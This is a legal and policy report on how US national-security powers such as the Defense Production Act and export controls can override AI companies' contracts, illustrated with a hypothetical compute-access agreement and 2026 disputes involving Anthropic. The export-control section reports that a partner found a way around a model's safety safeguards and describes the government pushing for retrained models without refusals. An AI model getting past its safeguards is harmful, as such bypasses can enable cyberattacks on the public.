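# How national-security powers can override private AI agreements: export controls, emergency economic powers and priority production laws

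## What is being judged: AI promises and the powers that can displace them

Most governments have legal powers to redirect, forbid, freeze or take over private business at short notice for national security reasons. Many of these powers are decades old. The US Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of all others and allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic, as Rozenshtein recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

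In 2026 the US government used such powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon threatened in February to invoke the DPA, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls (rules that require a licence before certain goods or technology go to a foreign country or person) to make the company cut off foreign users of its newest models. AI companies still make long-term promises, some for ten years or more. Anyone who drafts or relies on one needs to know whether it would hold if a government tried to override it.

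### Five kinds of promise

A private arrangement is a set of obligations that people or organisations take on by choice, such as a contract, a company charter or a published policy. A government can be a party to one, as the Pentagon is when it buys software. A commercial AI commitment is a promise an AI company makes in such an arrangement about who gets access, which uses it bars, how it handles safety, or who shares in control and profits. There are five kinds of these commitments, and even without government action, some bind the company much more tightly than others.

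Access and supply commitments set who gets models or computing power, when, and for how long. Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, amended theirs in April 2026. Under the published terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. These commitments can involve enormous sums. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing disclosed $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). Supply contracts are among the firmest private promises because they have a price and a counterparty who can sue.

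Limits on use bar a customer from using a lawfully bought product in certain ways. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI listed three "red lines" for the Pentagon's use of its models in classified work: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The contract wording it published prohibits less. It permits "all lawful purposes", and it rules out independent direction of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The government could later change the law or the policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, but in the published text only the directive on autonomous weapons carries a version date. This kind of promise is also odd because the customer it restrains holds the override powers.

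A safety policy is a company's public commitment about how it will test, guard and release its models. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework, and customers do not sign it. The policy dates from September 2023, and three successive versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A safety decision can also delay promised access without any government involvement. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A customer with a right to new models "on release day" probably has no claim during the pause.

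Ownership and voting rights decide who controls the company itself. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested outsiders, a special class of shares with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders' company would also receive a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. It would receive that share just before the public offering closed, which Anthropic (2026) expected to happen on 20 November. Rights in a charter are harder to undo than a policy but are not permanent. In its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

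The last kind of promise is to share benefits. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholder approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The nonprofit that holds part of OpenAI has made a comparable initial commitment of $25 billion, part of it for health research, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) found in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the companies had yet to settle how such plans would work, how transparent they would be and who would choose the beneficiaries. When a pledge names no beneficiary, no one is clearly in a position to sue over it.

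But how binding a promise is in private law is a poor guide to how likely a government is to override it. In an emergency, a government has little reason to interfere with a charitable pledge, but it may have strong reason to displace a fully enforceable supply contract that reserves machines it wants.

### Model weights and hosted access

A promise of access to an AI model can mean either a copy of the model's weights or hosted access. Weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers that it or its cloud provider controls, and the customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers.

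A partner that holds a model's weights can keep using that model after the supplier withdraws, while a partner with hosted access needs the developer to remain willing and legally free to serve it. Developers have reason to prefer hosting, because they lose most of their practical ability to enforce limits on use once they hand over the weights. OpenAI gave this as a reason for keeping its Pentagon deployment in the cloud, where it runs its own safety filters and can check that the customer respects the red lines.

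The law may also treat weights and remote access differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself, and doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export. So although having the weights would best protect a partner after delivery, a government's power to block access before then is also clearest for weights.

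### What makes a power an override power

An override power is a legal power that lets a government displace a private contract, company policy or ownership right for national-security reasons, without the parties' consent. A displaced contract can remain valid while the law forbids delivery or requires the supplier to fill a government order before the customer's.

Ordinary regulation interferes with contracts too, but usually more slowly. An agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes comments and sets a date for compliance. US export officials can skip those steps with an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company. The June order to Anthropic, probably a letter of this type, arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and within hours the company had withdrawn two models for everyone.

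Such a letter goes to one company, whereas a normal rule covers a class of firms, so competitors share the burden and can fight it together. An order to one company also gives its customers little warning and makes it easier for the government to play favourites or act on a grudge. In June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein.

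Courts can still review the use of these powers, but often late and on narrow grounds. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the statute under which judges normally review federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded their authority. Secrecy also makes review harder. Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the June order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. Disobeying a production order carries criminal penalties, so a company that objected to one would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein notes can come within days.

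Governments have only a weak duty to compensate people who lose the benefit of a contract. A government that compels delivery normally pays for what it receives, but that does not oblige it to compensate the customer whose order it delayed. Where an order forbids a delivery, the US Constitution's guarantee of compensation for property taken for public use seldom helps, because the government has taken nothing for its own use.

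These are all differences of degree. Some export controls are general rules with months of notice, and ordinary regulators also have emergency powers (a food-safety agency can stop sales very quickly). The definition excludes a company's own decision to pause a release. It also excludes a threat that isn't followed by an order, even if the threat has the same effect.

Override powers do five different things, each under its own type of law.

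| What the government does | Type of law | US example |
|---|---|---|
| Compel delivery: put its own orders first, or allocate supply | Priority production law | Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| Forbid transfer to a foreign country or person | Export control | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Freeze dealings: block property and transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency | Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 |
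| Exclude a supplier from covered government work | Procurement-security law | Supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems |
| Take control: force a sale, or requisition a business | Foreign-investment screening and requisition law | Presidential order to sell a company after an investment review |

A government can combine these powers or switch between them. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to compel its services under the DPA. Rozenshtein finds the two hard to reconcile, since a production order presupposes that the technology is essential to national defence. A contract clause that deals only with export bans therefore doesn't address the other powers in the table.

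### Why governments want these powers and partners fear them

The case for override powers is largely that a government may need to act within days of learning of a danger, in circumstances that no legislature foresaw. If a private contract could prevent it from acting, scarce computing power in a war would go to whoever had signed first, and companies could in effect sell exemptions from emergency law.

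Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also supported giving the government some power of this kind. Days before the June order, he published an essay arguing that the state should be able to stop or discourage the release of a leading-edge model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. As Rozenshtein pointed out, he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI development. Much of the disagreement is therefore about standards, procedure and who has to show what before the government acts.

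Foreign partners have a different problem, because they pay for years in advance and build services around a supplier they cannot quickly replace. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, a German economic research body, wrote that the June order exposed Europe's "vulnerability". By his figures, which DW reported, Europe controls less than 5% of global AI infrastructure, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that there was concern before the order, particularly in Europe, that Washington would use access to AI tools as geopolitical leverage. Martin Chorzempa, a researcher at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Axios that export controls always encourage the development of alternative suppliers.

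That last point gives governments a self-interested reason for restraint. Rozenshtein thought Washington wanted a quick settlement in June because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry, and the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. But a partner can only hope for this kind of restraint, since it has no way to enforce it.

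### The access agreement

The worked example throughout is an invented contract, the access agreement, between a US developer and three allied governments. The developer promises them:

- 30% of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, for ten years at $600 million a year;
- access to new models on release day;
- a ban on use of the models in autonomous weapons;
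- a seat each on a joint board with a veto over release.

The partners' share is 30,000 accelerators, at a total price of $6 billion. That is $20,000 per accelerator per year, or about $2.30 per hour of continuous use. An 18-day interruption, as long as the June order, would affect roughly $30 million of fees. The actual loss could be far larger if a tax office or a hospital system depended on the service.

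The cluster share and the release-day promise are access and supply commitments, and the weapons ban is a limit on use. The board seats give the partners a kind of voting right, based on contract instead of shares. There is no separate safety policy or profit sharing, although a veto over release could serve some of the same purposes as a safety policy. Unless otherwise stated, the cluster is in the United States and the partners have only hosted access.

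Sections 2 to 8 each briefly test the access agreement against a different power or rule. Formal action by the developer's own government comes first because it most directly determines whether performing the agreement is still lawful. Informal pressure and foreign governments come next, and the question of money follows once it is clear how the promise might fail.

1. Can the developer's government take the capacity or change the terms of use? (Section 2)
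2. Can it forbid delivery to foreign partners? (Section 3)
3. Can it block dealings or force a change of ownership? (Section 4)
4. Can it exclude the developer as a supplier, and would a court intervene? (Section 5)
5. Can it get what it wants by pressure, without a formal order? (Section 6)
6. What can other governments do, and what happens if two of them give opposite orders? (Section 7)
7. Who bears the loss if the developer cannot perform? (Section 8)
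8. Can the partners rely on a government's promise not to use its powers? (Section 9)
9. How should countries that want to govern AI together design their arrangements, given all this? (Section 10)

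## Checking production orders: can the government take the capacity or change the terms?

The US government can use Title I of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) to compel a company to deliver. Title I grants three powers that differ greatly in strength: priority, compelled contracting and allocation.

The priority power lets the government put its order ahead of a supplier's other orders. The supplier keeps selling the same products, but its other customers wait longer. Rozenshtein calls this power the Act's "workhorse", and agencies use it regularly in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. If the government used it on an AI company, the company would have to process the government's requests to a model before those of other customers.

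Compelled contracting lets the president make a company accept and perform an order it would rather refuse, if he finds the company capable of the work. Allocation is broader, letting him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". In principle, he could decide how much of a supplier's output each customer gets and on what terms.

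Priority hurts other customers only when something is in short supply. A developer can give one more customer access to a model without taking it away from anyone, but every request occupies accelerators for a time. The main danger of a priority order for the partners in the access agreement is therefore losing computing power. Under an allocation, the government might also try to rewrite the terms.

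### From finding to delivery

The legal standard for an ordinary order is low. The president, or an official acting for him, has to deem priority "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. Controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" requires a stricter finding that the material is "scarce and critical", and that the government cannot otherwise meet the defence need without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for legislators, presents this finding as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute applies it only to that kind of market-wide control. On the statute's wording, the Pentagon could put one order at the front of one developer's queue without any finding of scarcity, but the president would need the stricter finding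 to ration accelerators across the industry.

A rated order is normally a contract or purchase order that carries a priority rating and a delivery date. The Commerce Department runs the main set of rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which has two rating levels, DO and DX. DO orders take priority over all unrated work, and DX orders take priority over both.

The supplier must accept or reject the order in writing within a few weeks at most, and sooner for a DX order. It can refuse on the ground that it has promised the capacity to someone else only if that other order carries an equal or higher rating. If it cannot meet the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can, calculated as if it could postpone its unrated orders.

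The Commerce regulation at 15 C.F.R. 700.13 sets out the grounds for refusing an order. Rozenshtein picks out two that matter for AI. A company may refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". Another ground covers things a supplier makes only for its own use and has not recently sold, which would seem to fit a model that a developer runs internally and has never released. The Commerce Department can direct otherwise in all these cases, because they are default rules.

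A company with a rated order must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. The developer in the access agreement could therefore fall behind because of a rated order placed with another company, such as the firm that makes its accelerators.

The maximum fine for wilfully disobeying an order is $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, but a prison sentence is also possible. Representative Warren Davidson proposed raising the maximum fine to $100,000 in an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The Act also gives companies a reason to comply by shielding them from damages if doing so breaks a private contract (Section 8).

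### How officials have used the Act

Officials have used the three powers to very different extents. They have used priority ratings for many purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes uses of the whole Act ranging from expanding missile production to speeding up deliveries of baby formula. The main precedent for allocation is still the rationing of metals in the Korean War. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that officials have barely used the allocation power since. Rozenshtein quotes Baker as saying that its broad wording is the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

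The pandemic is the closest recent parallel to a shortage of computing power. Officials redirected supplies and gave vaccine contracts priority. But these were physical goods in a public health emergency, and the government wanted them as they were. It did not ask any vaccine maker to supply a different vaccine or drop its conditions of sale.

Joe Biden was the first president to apply the Act to advanced AI models. His 2023 executive order required developers to report on their training runs, model weights and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to find its flaws). It relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information from companies but not compel delivery. Republicans called even this "overreach", and the order has since been rescinded. Rozenshtein notes that the episode makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not cover AI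 at all. But it does little to support the claim that the government can order a company to change what it sells.

Much of the recent activity has been government funding under Title III. In October 2026, for example, the president announced up to $150 million to expand petroleum production, storage and logistics at US refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for the Act, compared with the at least $13.1 billion that the Congressional Research Service says Congress has appropriated for it since fiscal 2020.

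In June 2026 Trump invoked the Act again, this time for munitions. The war with Iran had run down US stocks, including critical interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In a memorandum of 11 June to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the president found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. This wording appears to come from Title VII, which allows the government to arrange voluntary agreements with and among companies. It does not match the Title I finding for compulsory production.

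There is plenty of precedent for using the Act to put a military order first, but very little for using it to take most of a company's output. There is almost none for using it to change a product's terms, which the Pentagon threatened to do in February.

### The February ultimatum

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon included the company's usage policy, which prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon originally accepted both limits. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum directing the department to put standard "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's two limits were incompatible with that language because each barred some uses that might be lawful.

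On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree to the Pentagon's terms. He warned that he would otherwise use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology on those terms. By then, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

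Hegseth did not have to specify which power he meant. Rozenshtein thought it was probably Title I and noted that the legal answer depends heavily on what the government demands. It could demand the same Claude model without the contract's limits, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove those limits from the model itself. After the deadline passed, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (Section 5), so courts did not test either demand as a production order.

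### The same model without the contract limits

The government's argument is that Claude has the same weights and capabilities with or without a usage policy. The policy is therefore a condition of sale, like a price or a payment date, and the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. If Anthropic replied that the Pentagon was refusing its regular terms, which is a valid ground for rejecting an order, the Commerce Department could set that ground aside.

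Anthropic would probably say that the limits are part of the service it offers. It does not sell anyone a version of Claude for unrestricted use, so the Pentagon is asking for something that does not exist as a commercial product. In that case, the company could refuse the order because it does not perform the service requested.

The regulation does not settle whether the government can make a company supply something new, and the statute is unclear. Agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the view that it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had meant companies to accept orders for products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

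Anthropic could support this argument with the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that an agency has vast power unless Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court had recently relied on the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government has a good answer to at least the broadest version of the argument, because the Defense Production Act is openly a law for directing the economy and Congress plainly authorised some compulsion. The doctrine helps a company more the further the government's demand is from the company's existing products.

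Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language favours the government somewhat. That seems right, but more because the government would be asking for so little to change than because of the word "conditions". A court could read "conditions" narrowly, to cover things like quantity and timing, but it would find it harder to accept that two identical sets of weights are different products because the paperwork differs.

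The position might be different if the developer enforces its policy as well as writing it. With hosted access, it may run filters that block certain requests or have staff review suspicious activity. An order to stop these checks falls somewhere between a change of terms and a change of product. Much would then depend on what the developer offers other customers. If it already gives even a few of them a version with fewer filters, the government can point to that version as an existing product.

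### A retrained model

Removing the contract limits might not give the Pentagon what it wants, because developers also train models to refuse some requests. A model trained this way may keep refusing after the usage policy is gone. The government might then order the company to retrain it.

The company's position is much stronger here. A retrained model looks like a new product in the ordinary sense, because engineers would have to make it and it would behave differently. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and that retraining is development. But this argument rests a broad power on a single definition, which is a weakness, especially if a court applies the major questions doctrine.

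The nearest precedent is the dispute between Apple and the FBI. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones, relying on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. In one of the cases a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". This precedent is of limited help to a developer because the Defense Production Act expressly gives the government substantive power to compel production, which the All Writs Act does not. But the Apple cases suggest that judges are uneasy about making a company build something that defeats a central feature of its product.

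A developer could also argue that forced retraining is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, then an order to remove limits on weapons and surveillance would force the company to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. But several justices doubted how far the principle goes, and a military system is a weak case for extending it. The comparison with a newspaper is rather strained because the model's audience would be government staff who had asked for its output.

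Both cases suggest that a limit on use is easiest to override when it exists only in the contract. A limit that the developer has trained into the model has better legal protection, and removing it takes time and expert staff. But training is a clumsy way to implement contract terms, because it may block uses that the parties wanted to allow and the customer cannot easily check that it works.

### When the Act expires, and how it may change

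Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, but has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. One lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. The other began in October 2025 and ended that November with the stopgap law *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The new expiry date was 30 January 2026, and in December the annual defence act moved it to 30 September 2026.

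Congress extended the Act by only ten weeks, from 30 September to 11 December 2026, through another stopgap law. The one-sentence section that changed the date appears in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate passed the law 90-6 in August and the House followed 370-48 on 1 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The president signed it the next day.

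The Act therefore remains in force until 11 December and will lapse after that unless Congress votes to extend it again. A House draft dated 8 December, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend stopgap funding to 19 March 2027. However, the Act's expiry date is in a separate provision, so extending the funding would not automatically extend the Act.

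The Act might lapse, but that possibility is not reliable protection for a ten-year contract. The last gap was short, and four sections of the Act never expire, including the one that shields companies from damages. The Commerce regulation also rests partly on the Selective Service Act, so the government would keep some power to put military orders first.

Members of the House have also proposed a longer renewal with tighter conditions. They introduced H.R. 7688, formally titled *To modernize and reauthorize the Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's threat. It would extend the Act to 30 September 2031, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41-0 on 15 April. There was no matching Senate bill as of mid-August. Davidson's June amendment carried the same reforms into the debate on the annual defence bill.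 For Title I, its text would make four changes that matter here:

- The president would have to deem an order "necessary", since "or appropriate" would go.
- The powers would have to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
- Control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market could last one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that defence needs require it.
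- Agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies.

The first change might have helped Anthropic in February. Other companies were already willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so it would have been harder to call an order to Anthropic necessary. But the president would still decide whether it was necessary, and courts rarely second-guess such national-security judgements.

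The emergency condition is weaker than it looks, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once. The amendment also puts the condition in the subsection on controlling the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting all of Title I, but if that subsection covers only market-wide controls, an ordinary rated order to one developer would still not require an emergency.

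The power to waive regulations could hurt AI companies, because a developer's grounds for refusing an order are in a regulation. If "critical technologies" includes AI models, an agency might waive those grounds to get a model faster. The Commerce Department can already direct a company to accept an order despite those grounds, so the change would be one of degree, but the amendment would give more agencies an explicit reason to override them.

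On 4 March, as the Financial Services Committee debated the renewal, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop the Defense Department from retaliating against developers that put safeguards on high-risk technologies. It failed on a party-line vote, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026). Liccardo had reminded colleagues that the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952. That precedent is of limited help against a production order, because Truman had no statute behind the seizure and Hegseth would have had one. The committee's two votes show bipartisan support for narrowing Title I in general, but not for protecting an AI company's right to set limits on military use.

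### What would be left for the partners

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order with the developer in the access agreement for 80,000 of the cluster's 100,000 accelerators. The developer might object that the order is for a service it does not perform, because it sells access to models and does not rent out raw computing power. That would be hard to argue, because the developer has promised three foreign governments a fixed share of the machines in the access agreement.

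If the developer accepts the order for 80% of the cluster, 20,000 accelerators remain for everyone else. If it divides them in the same proportions as before, the partners get 30%, or 6,000 accelerators instead of 30,000, an 80% reduction. At $20,000 per accelerator per year, that is $120 million worth of service under a contract priced at $600 million.

But a priority order doesn't require the developer to spread the shortage evenly among its other customers. The developer must fill the order first, and its contracts can determine who is supplied next. If the partners have a clause giving them first call on whatever remains, they lose nothing unless the government takes more than 70,000 accelerators. If every other customer has such a clause and the partners don't, the partners lose everything once the government takes 30,000.

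| Size of the rated order | Left for all other users | Partners' share, pro rata | Partners' share, first call | Partners' share, last in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that other users would otherwise fill the remaining 70% of the cluster. One of those users is probably the developer, which needs accelerators to train its next model. A pro rata clause is of little use if it applies only to outside customers and lets the developer keep its full share. The partners would also be much safer with "30,000 accelerators, with first call on any remaining capacity" than with "30% of the cluster", which the developer could read as 30% of whatever is available.

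A first-call clause still works under a priority order, because the government claims only its own place in the queue. An allocation order could cancel the clause, because the president could also decide how to divide the remaining 20,000. The clause is still worth having, since presidents have rarely allocated anything since the Korean War.

Whether the ban on autonomous weapons applies depends on what the government orders. If the government takes only the accelerators and runs its own software on them, the ban does not apply, because it covers only the developer's models. If the government orders the models too, the developer is in Anthropic's position and can argue that the ban is one of its regular terms. This argument will be more convincing if the same ban appears in all the developer's contracts, not just the one with the partners.

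The partners' veto over releases gives them little protection, because a customer's veto is not among the grounds for rejecting a rated order. Once a model is on the market, the partners can no longer veto its release. If the model is unreleased, the developer's best argument for rejecting the order is that it does not yet supply the model to anyone. That argument is weaker if the model was due to ship the following week and only the joint board's vote stopped it.

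## Checking export controls: can the government forbid delivery to foreign partners?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government stop a company from supplying foreigners, whether or not the government wants the product for itself. This threatens the three allied governments in the access agreement more directly than the Defense Production Act does. A production order would put other orders ahead of theirs, while an export control could cut off their supply and leave American customers unaffected. The Act also has no expiry date, and the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes it as permanent authority for the US export regulations.

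### Items, exports and releases

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover commodities (physical goods), software and technology. "Technology" here means information, such as a chip design, needed to develop, produce or use another item.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" as an export. It also counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. The law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in California shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer, the law treats the design as exported to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, according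 to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. This definition matters for AI because people can use a product for years without learning how it works.

A company checking whether it needs an export licence usually starts with the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a class of items in technical terms, gives it a classification number and sets out which destinations require a licence. Other rules depend on the recipient or the intended use, and can apply to items not on the list. For example, a company that knows its product is going to Russian military intelligence needs a licence whatever the product is.

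### Why a letter is faster than a rule

Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

A general control takes longer to prepare than a letter. Officials have to describe the item precisely enough for every exporter to know whether the control covers it, and then publish the text. The president must also give two congressional committees advance notice of any proposed amendment to the regulations. A letter doesn't amend the regulations, and it can identify the item by naming the product.

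Public comment makes only a limited difference, because Commerce can skip it for general rules too. The statute that exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review (Section 1), 50 U.S.C. 4821, also exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirements.

The loss of judicial review does the most harm to companies and their customers. Someone harmed by a federal agency's decision can normally ask a judge to set it aside as arbitrary, which forces the agency to defend its reasons and evidence. That claim is not available against an export control, with narrow exceptions, mainly for penalty proceedings. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, looked at the same exemption in an earlier export law and described licensing decisions as "final and unreviewable".

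That description is slightly too strong, because a few claims remain. In a case about an AI model, a judge could examine whether giving a foreigner access to the model was an export, since the Act gives Commerce no general power over products that stay in the country. She would probably not examine whether the model was dangerous.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

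The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, followed on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

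Allies also lost access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was partway through evaluating the new ones, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Until then, outsiders had to guess which law Commerce was using.

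On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the US government. The company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

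On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick partly eased the restrictions. It exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore came back first, for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic also made several commitments to the government (Section 6).

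Legion then dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Its lawyer complained that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

### What the two sides disputed

The government argued that someone had found a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found it. That partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export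 controls only when the company refused.

Anthropic first responded that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the software flaws involved as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it added that several weaker models it had tested, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter blocked more harmless requests too. According to Anthropic, researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

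Anthropic supplied far more detail than the government, but it was judging its own product. The outcome fits either account, since the new filter may have removed a real danger or given both sides a way to end a dispute over a minor one. It matters more to a foreign customer that the government did not have to prove its account to anyone before the models went offline or during the following 18 days.

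### Testing the letter's legal basis

Commerce cited two provisions in the letter. The first, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of an item reaching military intelligence in certain countries. These countries include Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as some heavily sanctioned states such as Iran and North Korea.

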